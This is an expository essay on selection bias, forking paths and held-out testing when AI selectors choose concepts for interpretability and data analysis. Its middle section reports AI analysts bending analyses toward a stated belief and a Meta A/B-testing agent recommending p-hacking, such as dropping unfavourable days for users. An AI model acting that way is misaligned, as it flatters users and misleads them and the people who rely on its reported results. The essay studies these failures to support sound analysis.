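Researchers have long known about the general problem. Neufeld and colleagues quote the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who warned about it in 1949, and the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". The best-documented case is from neuroscience, where a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scan measures activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. Researchers often pick out the interesting voxels and analyse only those, much as a selector shortens a concept bank.

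*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals had published in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), at least one analysis used the same data to choose what to test and to test it. Another 20 gave too little detail to tell.

They also demonstrated the effect of circularity with brain scans. Volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to select voxels that responded differently between any two conditions. They then split the data in half, trained a program on one half to recognise the condition from the brain activity, and tested it on the other. The program identified both the type of object and the kind of judgment with over 90% accuracy. It did equally well when the researchers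 replaced the brain data with random numbers.

When they selected the voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the kind of judgment also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of object was still about 75%. So the finding about objects was real but exaggerated, while the finding about judgments was entirely an artefact, and nothing in the original analysis distinguished the two. Dividing the data hadn't helped at first because they had selected the voxels before dividing it.

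In a second simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues modeled a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for multiple tests, and then compared A with B inside it. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs, instead of about five. The second comparison used the same data, so it included the noise that had raised activity in A and helped some voxels into the region. Choosing concepts by one link and then testing another on the same data carries a similar risk, as when Pong concepts are chosen by their Q-values and then tested on the action link.

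In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) examined reported correlations between brain activity and personality or emotion. They reasoned that measurement error should keep such correlations below about 0.74, even if the underlying link were perfect, yet published values included 0.88 and 0.96. They asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had chosen their voxels, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had selected voxels for their correlation with the trait and then reported the correlation in those same voxels. Most of the implausibly high values came from these articles.

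Vul and colleagues reproduced the effect with stock prices. They compared ten days of temperature readings from a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, with 3,315 stocks and other securities, and kept those with the strongest correlations, which averaged −0.87. Small samples easily produce averages this strong, because with ten observations a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 in magnitude to pass a strict test.

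In *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, Nichols and Poline (2009) called Vul et al.'s argument overstated and said it came down to points the field already knew, including the need to correct for multiple tests. They had a point about false positives, since a proper correction gives good reason to believe that some correlation exists. But it doesn't make the reported size right, and readers take a correlation of 0.88 as a measure of strength. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think that all 57 papers were wrong in their main claims, and they allowed that many of the distortions might be small.

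### When the bias is small

Choosing and testing concepts on the same data overstates confidence less when the effects are strong. In the simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, the 90% interval for the top candidate contained the true value in 78% of datasets when the signal was of medium strength and in 89% when it was strong. With a strong signal, the selector picks the same candidate almost every time, so its choice hardly depends on the sample. Some concepts in Pong probably have effects this strong, such as whether the paddle is level with the ball as it arrives. The concepts that only just made the list of 57 deserve more doubt.

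More data reduces the exaggeration but not the number of false positives. With 20,000 independent episodes instead of 200, the best null concept would typically have a negligible correlation of 0.02 instead of 0.21. But its p-value would still be about 0.003, so the larger sample doesn't help an analyst who reports only p-values. The 200,000 steps that Raman and colleagues recorded also contain far less information than 200,000 independent observations would, because consecutive moments of a rally are much alike.

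Testing fewer candidate concepts also lowers the risk of a false positive. With three independent null concepts, the chance of at least one false positive is 14%, which is a minor problem compared with the near-certainty of one with 228.

If the selector never saw the reward data, directly or through its training, selection adds no bias to a test of whether a concept is linked to the reward. An analyst who tests 57 concepts would still expect about three false positives if none were linked to it, but a reader can see how many tests there were and divide the significance threshold by 57. If the selector did use the reward data, the correction has to cover all 228 candidates, including the 171 that a published list would leave out. For regression coefficients, that correction may not be enough, because each coefficient also depends on which other concepts the selector kept.

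## Does the problem remain if the AI ran only one test?

A language model can choose a concept without computing 228 correlations. It might read a few recorded games of Pong, suggest that the agent scores more when the ball is above the paddle, and test only that. With only one test, there seems to be nothing to correct for.

The problem remains even if the AI ran only one test, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. A p-value is a probability over all the datasets that chance could have produced, so it depends on what the analyst would have done with each of them. If different data would have led to a different test, that test belongs in the calculation even though nobody ran it.

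They distinguish four procedures. *y* is the data, *T* is the result of a test, and φ stands for all the choices that go into the test, such as which concept to use and which games to leave out.

- *T*(*y*): only one test is possible.
- *T*(*y*; φ): many tests are possible, and the researcher picks one before seeing the data.
- *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)): the researcher runs one test, but would have run another if the data had been different.
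- *T*(*y*; φ<sub>best</sub>(*y*)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best one. This is "fishing", or p-hacking.

Researchers accused of multiple testing often reply that they didn't try many tests in search of a result, and Gelman and Loken generally believe them. But these researchers may still have chosen their test after looking at the data. They may not even have noticed making a choice, because only one analysis seemed sensible given that data.

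### Red and pink shirts

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a psychology paper in which Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. The data came from 100 women on the internet and 24 students. When Gelman criticised the paper, Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test this one hypothesis, which came from earlier research.

Gelman and Loken accept that, but point out that the hypothesis left many choices open. Beall and Tracy combined red and pink, although a difference in either colour alone would also have fit their theory. They compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle, which they counted as peak fertility, with all other days. Another paper on fertility, in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and ignored the rest. If many women had worn red in the first days of the cycle,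 Beall and Tracy could have switched to a similar comparison and truthfully said they were following the literature. They could also have published an effect that appeared in only one of their two samples.

Three definitions of the colour, two comparisons and three choices of sample give 18 possible tests of one hypothesis. Gelman and Loken conclude that the evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than the p-value suggests, not that the hypothesis is false.

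### One concept from 200 games

Suppose a language model reads records of 20 of 200 Pong episodes, names the concept that seems most strongly associated with a high score, and tests it once on all 200. It would have named a different concept if chance had produced different results in those 20 episodes.

If we again assume that all 228 concepts are null and independent, and that the model spots the strongest correlation in the games it reads, its single test gives a p-value below 0.05 roughly 13% of the time instead of 5%. That rises to more than half the time if it reads 100 of the 200 games. If it reads all 200, a false positive is practically certain, as it would be if the model had run all 228 tests.

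A real language model would judge correlations less accurately, and real Pong concepts overlap, so the true rates would probably be lower. But a language model can make up concepts that aren't in any bank, such as "the rally has lasted more than ten hits". The analyst then can't count the alternatives, which the Bonferroni correction requires.

An AI selector has one advantage over Beall and Tracy, because an analyst can find out what it would have chosen with other data. The analyst can shuffle the final scores among the 200 episodes to break any real link between them, then ask the model to choose again. If it picks a different concept after each shuffle, its choice depends on the reward data. If it keeps picking the same one, its choice probably depends on prior information about Pong.

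### Why knowing the reward rule is harmless

Suppose the model gets the reward rule but no recorded games. It infers that a player has to hit the ball, and chooses the concept "the paddle is level with the ball". It would have chosen the same concept whatever happened in the 200 episodes, so the single test keeps its 5% error rate.

The model doesn't even have to give the same answer every time. Suppose it names concept *c* with probability π<sub>*c*</sub>, and this randomness has nothing to do with the recorded games. If every concept is null, the chance of a false positive is

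Σ π<sub>*c*</sub> × Pr(*p<sub>c</sub>* < 0.05) = Σ π<sub>*c*</sub> × 0.05 = 0.05,

because the probabilities π<sub>*c*</sub> add up to 1. This no longer works for a selector that has seen the reward data, because it tends to choose a concept in exactly those samples where luck has made the concept's p-value small.

Mark Rubin, who has written about Gelman and Loken's argument, says forking paths occur when researchers use information from their sample to decide which analyses to perform. This definition fits the distinction above, because the reward rule is not information from the sample.

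Knowing the rule can even make a significant result more trustworthy. Suppose a test detects a real link 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time. If an analyst tests 100 concepts and ten have a real link, the analyst can expect eight true findings and 4.5 false ones, so over a third of the findings are false. If knowing the rule helps the selector propose 100 concepts of which 50 have a real link, the analyst can expect 40 true findings and 2.5 false ones, so about 6% are false. Making findings more reliable in this way doesn't help with important concepts that the selector never proposes.

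### Selectors that know a bit of both

Many selectors know the rule and have some contact with the data. In each case, the problem depends on whether different luck in the tested games could have led to a different test.

The analyst can undo the protection by asking for more suggestions. Suppose the model names a concept from the rule alone, the test finds nothing, and the analyst asks for another. If the analyst tests up to five independent null concepts this way, the chance of a false positive is 23%. The model never saw a reward, but the analyst saw the results and helped select the concept. iTRACE's vote among 50 answers from GPT-4o keeps the protection because the count didn't use rewards. Keeping whichever list trained the best policy would have removed it.

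An analyst can also take a concept from the rule but set its details using the data. For example, "the ball is close to the paddle" needs a distance in pixels. An analyst who tries several distances and keeps the one with the clearest result has the same problem as Beall and Tracy, no matter how early the concept was chosen. The person who writes the prompt can also leak information by watching the recorded games first and then describing the environment in a way that hints at what went well.

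Selectors that use the recorded games but not the rewards, such as the variance selector, are often safe. But a language model given the recorded frames may still get information about the rewards, because Atari Pong shows the score at the top of the screen.

The selector may also remember published results. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), some AI analysts repeated published findings about a well-known dataset instead of analysing the data. A selector that recalls results in this way counts as having seen the reward data, even if its prompt contained only the rule.

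### Choices inside an interpretability study

Pong concepts are simpler to test than claims about the inside of a language model. For a language model, a researcher has to choose the prompts, the layer to examine, how strongly a feature must respond to count as active, and how to word the concept. The researcher also has to choose a metric for the model's behaviour and a type of ablation, which means disabling part of the network to see what changes. Options include setting activations to zero, replacing them with an average, or copying them from a different prompt.

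Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices matter. Mahale looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A circuit is the small set of connections inside the network that produces an answer. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation, and turned each resulting circuit into a standard statement about which layers produced the answer and how many components were involved.

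Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, at 41%, was that the early layers were responsible, followed by the late layers at 28%. Using the same metric throughout reduced the disagreement to 59%. When Mahale ignored the number of components and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed on which layers were responsible.

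The study covered one small model and one task, and the combinations that produced no circuit were unevenly spread across the metrics. Mahale also fixed the grid in advance and ran all of it, so the results show how much freedom researchers have, not how often they exploit it. A researcher who commits to one combination before seeing any results avoids forking paths, but an equally competent colleague could still reach the opposite conclusion with a different one.

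Some choices are so small that few people would think to report them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested whether two versions of a model relied on the same attention heads, the components that move information between words, by comparing the ten highest-scoring heads in each version. The overlap was high when they used a fixed rule to break ties between heads with equal scores, but fell sharply when they broke ties at random.

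Differences in method have also led to contradictory published explanations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies of small networks that had learned group operations, which are rules for combining things such as rotations or reorderings. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explained the networks in terms of representations, matrices that stand in for the elements of the group. Four networks trained on the same group from different random seeds each used a different set of representations. Stander and colleagues (2024) instead explained such networks in terms of cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one.

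The third study, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), brought the two explanations into one framework. Lan and colleagues say it showed that both were partly right but could not be compared because of differences in method. For instance, the coset pattern is enough for perfect accuracy only if several other conditions hold, and Stander and colleagues had not explicitly checked how far they did.

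Lan and colleagues warn that small choices of method can produce very different explanations that look equally plausible. For example, ranking components by the model's raw scores instead of its probabilities can change which ones seem important. Two teams can therefore reach different explanations even if neither chose its method after seeing the results. But a selector that sees the results first can nearly always find a reasonable method that supports them.

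### How AI analysts use their freedom

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether AI agents use this freedom to support what they already believe. They didn't study interpretability. One of their four questions was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, which 42 human research teams had already investigated using the same survey data. The average effects found by teams that favoured immigration and teams that opposed it differed by 0.028.

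Miao and colleagues gave AI agents a short paragraph stating one belief or the other and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The two groups' average effects differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, so that there was no real link to find, the groups still differed by 0.008.

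The groups began with nearly identical results, which diverged over the ten rounds. An agent with anti-immigration views took a negative association as evidence for its position, while an agent with the opposite views attributed a nearly identical association to differences between countries and set out to adjust for them. The final choice of what to report widened the gap.

Across all four questions, an AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 reports (86%). In a sample of 40 reports, a majority of three human reviewers with PhD-level statistical training passed 31, although they often disagreed with one another. Such a review can show whether an analysis is defensible, but not whether the agent chose it for its result.

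These agents had 100 results to choose from, so they were closer to fishing for a favourable result than to running a single test. Bertran and colleagues let their AI analysts decide how much to explore, but specified in advance which quantity to estimate. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, and 3,303 passed an AI audit. Telling the analyst that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but encouraging it to look for support made a large one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones. The audit removed many of the most aggressive analyses, but a gap remained.

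The two studies seem to disagree about whether a belief alone is enough to bias an AI analyst. The requirement to run 100 models may explain this, since a mild preference has more effect when there are more results to choose from. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps even when they fixed the quantity to estimate, so whether that quantity is fixed probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

Users outside research also ask for this sort of help. Meta has an AI agent that helps its staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report that in some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as dropping days with unfavourable results. One user asked it whether any seven-day period was statistically significant. Another noticed that the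 result became significant without a particular date and asked for valid reasons to remove it. An agent that tries to please its user could just as easily find a layer, a threshold or a set of games for which the user's favourite concept matters.

### Exploring openly

A researcher could reply to Gelman and Loken that a different dataset would have led to a different paper, and should have, because scientists ought to report what they find. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this. They say much of their own work depends on looking at the data first, and they ask only that researchers who do the same stop presenting the p-value as if they hadn't looked.

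Some discoveries can hardly be made without exploring the data beyond any planned test. In a comment on a blog post by Gelman, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a statistician recalls a cancer dataset in which the results depended strongly on the weekday of the biopsy. The laboratory processed Friday's samples on Monday, after extra time in the freezer. Daley and colleagues make a similar distinction at Meta, where staff may look anywhere when hunting for a fault but should base product launch decisions on measures and a duration fixed before the experiment.

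The usual way to fix a test in advance is to preregister it, which means publishing the full plan before collecting the data. For a Pong concept, the plan would include the exact wording, any threshold in pixels, the number of games, the measure of success and the reasons for excluding a game. Gelman and Loken describe a team that found a large, significant effect and then repeated the experiment with a fixed plan before publishing. The team estimated that the second experiment had a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect, but the result was not significant (p = 0.59).

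Preregistration works less well for studies of a language model that anyone can already run. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that the protection depends on the data not existing yet, whereas a researcher can privately try every analysis on a released model and then register the one that worked. It proposes registering the analysis for the next model released. That may suit claims about language models in general, but a finding about the next model doesn't explain the current one's behavior.

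Gelman prefers to report all the relevant comparisons, ideally in a multilevel model, which estimates them together and pulls the noisiest ones towards the average. Similarly, in a multiverse analysis, researchers run every defensible version of an analysis and publish the whole range of results. This used to take a lot of work, but each of Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes, cost $1.68 and left a complete record of the models it had tried.

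They use these records to calculate an m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run on the same data. If *t*<sub>0</sub> is the reported result and *T* is the result of a randomly chosen acceptable analysis, then

*m* = 2 × min{Pr(*T* ≤ *t*<sub>0</sub>), Pr(*T* ≥ *t*<sub>0</sub>)}.

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues ran 60 agents with positive, negative or neutral views and kept the 4,392 analyses that passed review. The m-value is twice the share of these analyses with results at least as extreme as the reported one, in the same direction. One human analysis had found an effect about 12 standard errors below zero. About 1.5% of the agents' analyses had results at least that low, so its m-value was 0.03.

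If the human analyses had been typical of this collection, 5% of them would have had m-values below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, including 40% of the statistically significant ones. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. It might also mean that people analyse data differently from AI agents, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that no agent had tried. An analysis with a low m-value is unusual, but it is sometimes the best one.

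A high m-value can't rule out luck either, because every analysis in the collection uses the same data. One of Pong's 228 null concepts happens to have the strongest positive correlation with the score. If the agents test that concept and vary only the threshold and the statistical model, most of their analyses will find the same chance correlation, and the m-value will be high. If they also vary the concept, it ranks first out of 228 and its m-value is 2/228, or less than 0.01. So an m-value for a chosen concept means little unless the alternatives include the other concepts that the selector could have chosen.

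The record also needs to include the code, because written reports leave decisions out. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) used language models to extract the decisions from 204 of Bertran and colleagues' AI analyses and 19 human analyses of the same question about football referees. It found 317 points at which analyses could differ, with 777 options in total. At 17 of these points, at least a quarter of the analyses faced the choice and were genuinely split. About 7–9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the report, although this figure roughly doubled when a different language model read the analyses. The list that Bertran and colleagues had used was missing 60% of the most common decision points.

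If a selector ran only one test, even a complete log of its work contains only that test. Gelman and Loken worry about the other tests it would have run if the data had been different, and someone can find those only by running the selector again on different or shuffled data.

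## When does fresh data solve the problem?

Data splitting lets an analyst test a selector's choice without knowing what else it might have chosen, because the test uses data the selector never had. The analyst randomly divides the recorded games into two parts, lets the selector use one in any way, and tests the chosen concepts on the held-out part. In *Post-Model-Selection Inference* (2019), a page in an online notebook, the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls splitting "simple, radical, almost a-theoretical" and wonders why it isn't everybody's default.

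### Why it works

Let *A* be the games the selector uses, *B* the held-out games, and *S*(*A*) the concept it chooses. If concept *c* is null, then

Pr(*p<sub>c</sub>*(*B*) < 0.05 | *S*(*A*) = *c*) = Pr(*p<sub>c</sub>*(*B*) < 0.05) = 0.05.

The first equality holds because *A* and *B* are independent, so the selector's choice gives no information about luck in the held-out games. The second is the usual guarantee for a concept fixed in advance. With respect to *B*, the selector is in the same position as one given only the reward rule.

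This argument holds however *S* works, whether it is an integer programme, a language model with an unrecorded prompt, or a researcher browsing through replays. Neufeld and colleagues count this among the main advantages of splitting. The same reasoning applies to confidence intervals, separately for each possible choice. When the selector picks a useless concept, a 90% interval from the held-out games still contains the true value 90% of the time, whereas Bonferroni intervals fell short in such cases in their simulation.

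After splitting the games, the analyst still has to correct for the number of tests run on the held-out ones. If the selector keeps 57 concepts, the analyst has to divide the significance threshold by 57, but can ignore the 171 concepts that the selector rejected.

### What it costs

A confidence interval narrows with the square root of the number of observations. If the analyst holds out half of 200 episodes, the interval is about 1.4 (√2) times as wide as it would be with all of them. For a correlation near zero, the margin of error grows from about 0.14 to 0.20.

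Splitting the data also makes real links easier to miss. A concept with a true correlation of 0.2 passes the ordinary threshold in 81% of samples of 200 episodes, but only 51% of samples of 100. That is still better than using all 200 episodes and correcting for 228 tests, which lowers the rate to 19%. A long shortlist removes this advantage, since correcting for 57 tests on the held-out half lowers the rate to about 9%. In this example, splitting finds more real links than the full correction only if the shortlist has fewer than about a dozen concepts. This assumes that the selector shortlists the right concept, which is harder with half the data. However, the full correction isn't available when nobody can count the alternatives, as when a language model invents its own concepts.

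Neufeld and colleagues simulated this trade-off with 200 observations, using 50%, 75% or 90% of them to form groups and the rest to estimate each group's average. Using more data to form the groups brought them closer to the true ones but gave wider intervals for their averages. Sometimes no held-out observation fell into a group, which made its interval infinitely wide. A rare Pong concept could have the same problem if it never occurred in the held-out games.

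The result also depends on which episodes land in which half. If two concepts are equally strongly linked to the score, two random halves of the same 200 episodes will rank them differently about a third of the time. Two random splits will also disagree about a third of the time on whether a concept with a true correlation of 0.2 is significant. An analyst who tries several splits and reports the most favourable one is again choosing what to report based on the results, so the split has to be fixed before anyone sees them.

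### Episodes, seeds and environments

The proof assumes that the two parts are independent, but the frames of a video game aren't. If an analyst has 200 episodes of 1,000 frames each and assigns the frames at random to two halves, every episode will have about 500 frames in each half. A concept that holds for 30% of an episode's frames in one half will hold for about 30% of them in the other, and the episode's final score is the same in both. If the best of 228 null concepts has a correlation of 0.21 with the score in the selection half, it will therefore have almost the same correlation in the held-out half, so the split doesn't correct for the selection. An analyst who also treats the 100,000 held-out frames as separate observations will get a p-value that is far too small.

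Each episode should therefore go entirely into one half or the other. Counting episodes also gives a more realistic idea of how much data there is. If a game of Pong takes 2,000 steps, the 200,000 steps that Raman and colleagues recorded amount to 100 games.

Episodes are the right unit if the claim is about one trained agent playing Pong. The analyst doesn't have to split the recorded games, because a simulator can produce as many new episodes as needed after the selector has finished. The selector can use all 200 recorded games, and the test can use 2,000 new ones. But the new episodes have to differ from each other, and if neither the game nor the agent has any randomness, episodes from the same starting position will be identical.

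The new episodes also need their own rewards. If the analyst applies the old Q-network to the new frames and tests concepts against its estimates, any mistake the network learned from the original recording will reappear. The test would then confirm a link with the network's estimates, but not necessarily with reward. Using the points the agent actually wins and loses in the new games avoids this.

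Many claims are broader and concern any agent trained in a certain way. Two agents that differ only in their training seed can learn different habits, so the sample size for these claims is the number of training runs. Raman and colleagues ran every experiment with six seeds. A million extra games from those six agents would show precisely how each one plays, but the sample would still be six training runs.

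Splitting so few seeds makes estimates much less precise. A standard 95% interval for an average extends about 1.05 standard deviations either side with six seeds, and about 2.5 with three. If a concept's effect has the same sign in all three held-out agents, a simple sign test gives a p-value of 0.25, the lowest possible with three agents. Training more agents is the only real remedy, and each can take hours.

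When a claim is about a selection method in general, each environment counts as one observation, and Raman and colleagues had five. They compared settings for DRS in CartPole and MiniGrid, so Pong, Boxing and Glucose were in effect held out from that choice. With perfect concept values, DRS did best in two of those three, which is encouraging but could easily be luck.

### When the categories come from the data

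Social scientists faced a version of this problem before language models could propose concepts. They often want to measure how an experiment changes people's written answers, but don't know in advance which categories to sort them into. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) call the rule that turns a text into categories a codebook function, whether a person or an algorithm applies it. Researchers usually develop this rule by reading the answers.

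Egami and colleagues show that when researchers create categories after seeing the responses, they risk overfitting, and the categories themselves can depend on who was treated. For example, an experiment might have four people. The first two would write about candidates' morals if treated and taxes if untreated. The other two would write about polarisation if treated and immigration if untreated. If chance assigns the treatment to the first two, the researcher sees answers about morals and immigration and creates those two categories. If the last two are treated instead, the categories are taxes and polarisation. If the first and third are treated, all four topics become categories.

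Each person's recorded outcome now depends on who else received the treatment, even if the four never met. Standard methods for estimating causal effects assume it doesn't. Without a fixed set of categories, it isn't clear what quantity an estimate should match. A concept bank written after reading recorded games has the same problem.

They suggest developing the categories on one part of the data and estimating effects on the other, with an even split by default. More data for discovery allows finer categories, and more data for testing gives tighter estimates. The test data should be representative of the population the claim is about, but the discovery data can include other material if it is similar enough to help.

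Researchers can revise the categories as often as they like on the discovery part. Before opening the held-out part, they should fix the labels, choose example texts and write down the analysis, including any correction for multiple tests. They then use the held-out part once. Egami and colleagues apply this rule even to preparatory steps such as cleaning the text, and suggest that an outside party, such as a survey firm, could keep the held-out data until researchers are ready to use it. If an AI selector has access to a researcher's files, the researcher could similarly store the held-out games where it can't read them.

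### HypotheSAEs

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) combine automated discovery with a held-out test. Their method, HypotheSAEs, searches a collection of texts for concepts that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline.

1. It converts each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and trains an SAE on the embeddings. This produces roughly a thousand features without using any outcomes.
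2. It selects features with the lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. For a numerical outcome *y*, the lasso minimises (1/*N*) Σ (*y<sub>i</sub>* − *z<sub>i</sub>*·*β*)² + *λ* Σ |*β<sub>j</sub>*|, where *z<sub>i</sub>* holds the feature values for text *i*. The method adjusts *λ* until exactly 20 coefficients are non-zero.
3. GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a selected feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and proposes a concept that distinguishes them. It does this three times. GPT-4o-mini then applies each proposal to 200 other texts, and the method keeps the one that best matches the feature.
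4. GPT-4o-mini marks which held-out texts contain each of the 20 concepts, and a single regression on all 20 tests their links with the outcome.

The last step tests the named concept instead of the feature that produced it. This is the right thing to test, because readers see only the name, and a poor name can lose the link. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on the loss. Let *S* be the gap in the average outcome between texts with and without some property, with outcomes between 0 and 1. The gap for the named concept differs from the gap for the feature by at most

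δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr(concept absent), Pr(feature inactive)).

Precision is the share of texts with the concept that also activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that also contain the concept. Suppose a feature has a gap of 0.30, precision and recall are both 0.9, and the concept and the feature are each present in 5% of texts. Then δ is about 0.105, and the concept's gap is at least 0.19.

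Movva and colleagues tried the method on three collections:

| Texts | Outcome | Training | Validation | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of Upworthy headlines | Which got more clicks | 8,800 | 1,000 | 4,400 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | Rating from 1 to 5 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| US congressional speeches, 2005–07 | Speaker's party | 114,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 |

They learned the concepts from the training and validation texts. On the held-out texts, they divided the 5% threshold by 20, so a concept needed a p-value below 0.0025. In each of the three collections, 15 of the 20 concepts passed, 45 in total. If all 60 had been null, an average of 0.15 would have passed, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For example, headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked got more clicks, and headlines that asked the reader a question got fewer.

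They gave three other methods the same test. NLParam, which trains a network on the outcomes and names its neurons, had 24 significant concepts. BERTopic, which sorts texts into topics, had 23. HypoGeniC, which shows a language model labelled examples and asks for hypotheses, had 20. To limit costs, NLParam and HypoGeniC learned from at most 20,000 texts, far fewer than HypotheSAEs used for the reviews and speeches. But the difference was largest for the headlines, where every method could use the whole training set. HypotheSAEs had 15 significant concepts there, and the others had five or fewer.

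With held-out sets this large, a significant link can still be very weak. For example, one of the 15 concepts for the speeches was "discusses economic growth or growth rates". The share of Republican speakers was only one percentage point higher among speeches with this concept than among those without it.

Upworthy had used some headlines in more than one experiment, so splitting the data by experiment could put the same headline in both the training and held-out sets. Movva and colleagues also made sure that no identical headline appeared in both. The congressional speeches carry a similar risk. If one senator's speeches are in both sets, that senator's pet phrase can look like a habit of the whole party.

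### Looking at the held-out data more than once

A held-out set protects only the first round of tests. If an analyst tells the language model which concepts failed and asks for replacements, the new concepts depend on the held-out games and must be tested on fresh games. An AI agent can go through hundreds of such rounds in an afternoon.

If the data come from a simulator, the analyst can record new games for each round. For data that can't be replaced so easily, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, devised a reusable holdout. The analyst never sees the held-out data and can only send questions to an algorithm called Thresholdout. A question has to be about an average of values between 0 and 1, such as the share of games whose winner a certain rule predicts correctly. For each question, Thresholdout takes the following steps:

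1. It computes the average on the training data, which the analyst can see, and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. A little random noise blurs the threshold.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
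4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise ensures that no single held-out game has much influence on the answers, a property known as differential privacy. The analyst therefore learns little about the quirks of these particular games and can't tailor new concepts to them. Questions don't count against the budget as long as the training data give roughly the right answer, so a careful analyst can ask a great many. Dwork and colleagues prove that the permitted number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set.

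Their guarantee requires a lot of data, however. Suppose an analyst wants to ask 228 questions, with a budget of ten, and wants all the answers to be within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability. Their theorem guarantees this only with about 15 million independent games. If the analyst had fixed all 228 questions in advance, about 460 games would have been enough. The algorithm may work with far fewer than 15 million, but an analyst with 100 held-out games can't rely on the theorem.

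Machine learning competitions have a narrower version of the problem, because entrants see a score after each submission and use it to adjust the next. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions an algorithm by Blum and Hardt that reuses a held-out set solely to keep such a leaderboard accurate.

### Held-out data that the language model has already read

Splitting also fails if the language model memorised the dataset in training. Its choice of concepts may then depend on both halves, even though the prompt contained only one. A new random split doesn't help, because the model may have learned from the whole dataset. An agent with internet access can also look the data up.

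All three collections that Movva and colleagues used are public, and other researchers have published findings about the headlines and the speeches, so some of this may well have been in GPT-4o's training data. How much that matters depends on what the language model does. In HypotheSAEs, the lasso picks the features using the training set, and GPT-4o only describes the texts that activate them. A published finding in GPT-4o's training data could therefore affect the wording of a concept, but not which features are selected. The risk is greater in HypoGeniC, because its language model is given the outcomes and proposes the hypotheses. It might repeat a published result that was based on the same Upworthy headlines now in the held-out set.

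New episodes of Pong avoid this problem, and so do votes comparing chatbots' answers if people cast them after the model's training ended. Unpublished data are the next best choice, as long as nobody has pasted them into a chatbot whose developer trains on conversations.

### The same model names and scores

Some concepts, such as "has an ironic tone", require judgment, whereas "the ball is above the paddle" can be measured. If a language model proposes the irony concept and then marks the held-out texts for it, the marks may reflect the model's own interpretation of irony, or its prediction of the outcome, instead of the written definition. The link with the outcome would be real and would appear in any new sample, but a person applying the same definition might not find it. HypoGeniC uses one model to propose and mark concepts by default. HypotheSAEs uses GPT-4o to name concepts and GPT-4o-mini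 to mark texts for them, but both models come from OpenAI and may share some quirks.

A second rater can reveal the problem. Researchers usually measure agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*),

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of texts on which they agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance. If each of two raters finds a concept in 10% of texts and they agree on 90% of all texts, this seems impressive. But chance alone would give 82%, so *κ* is only 0.44.

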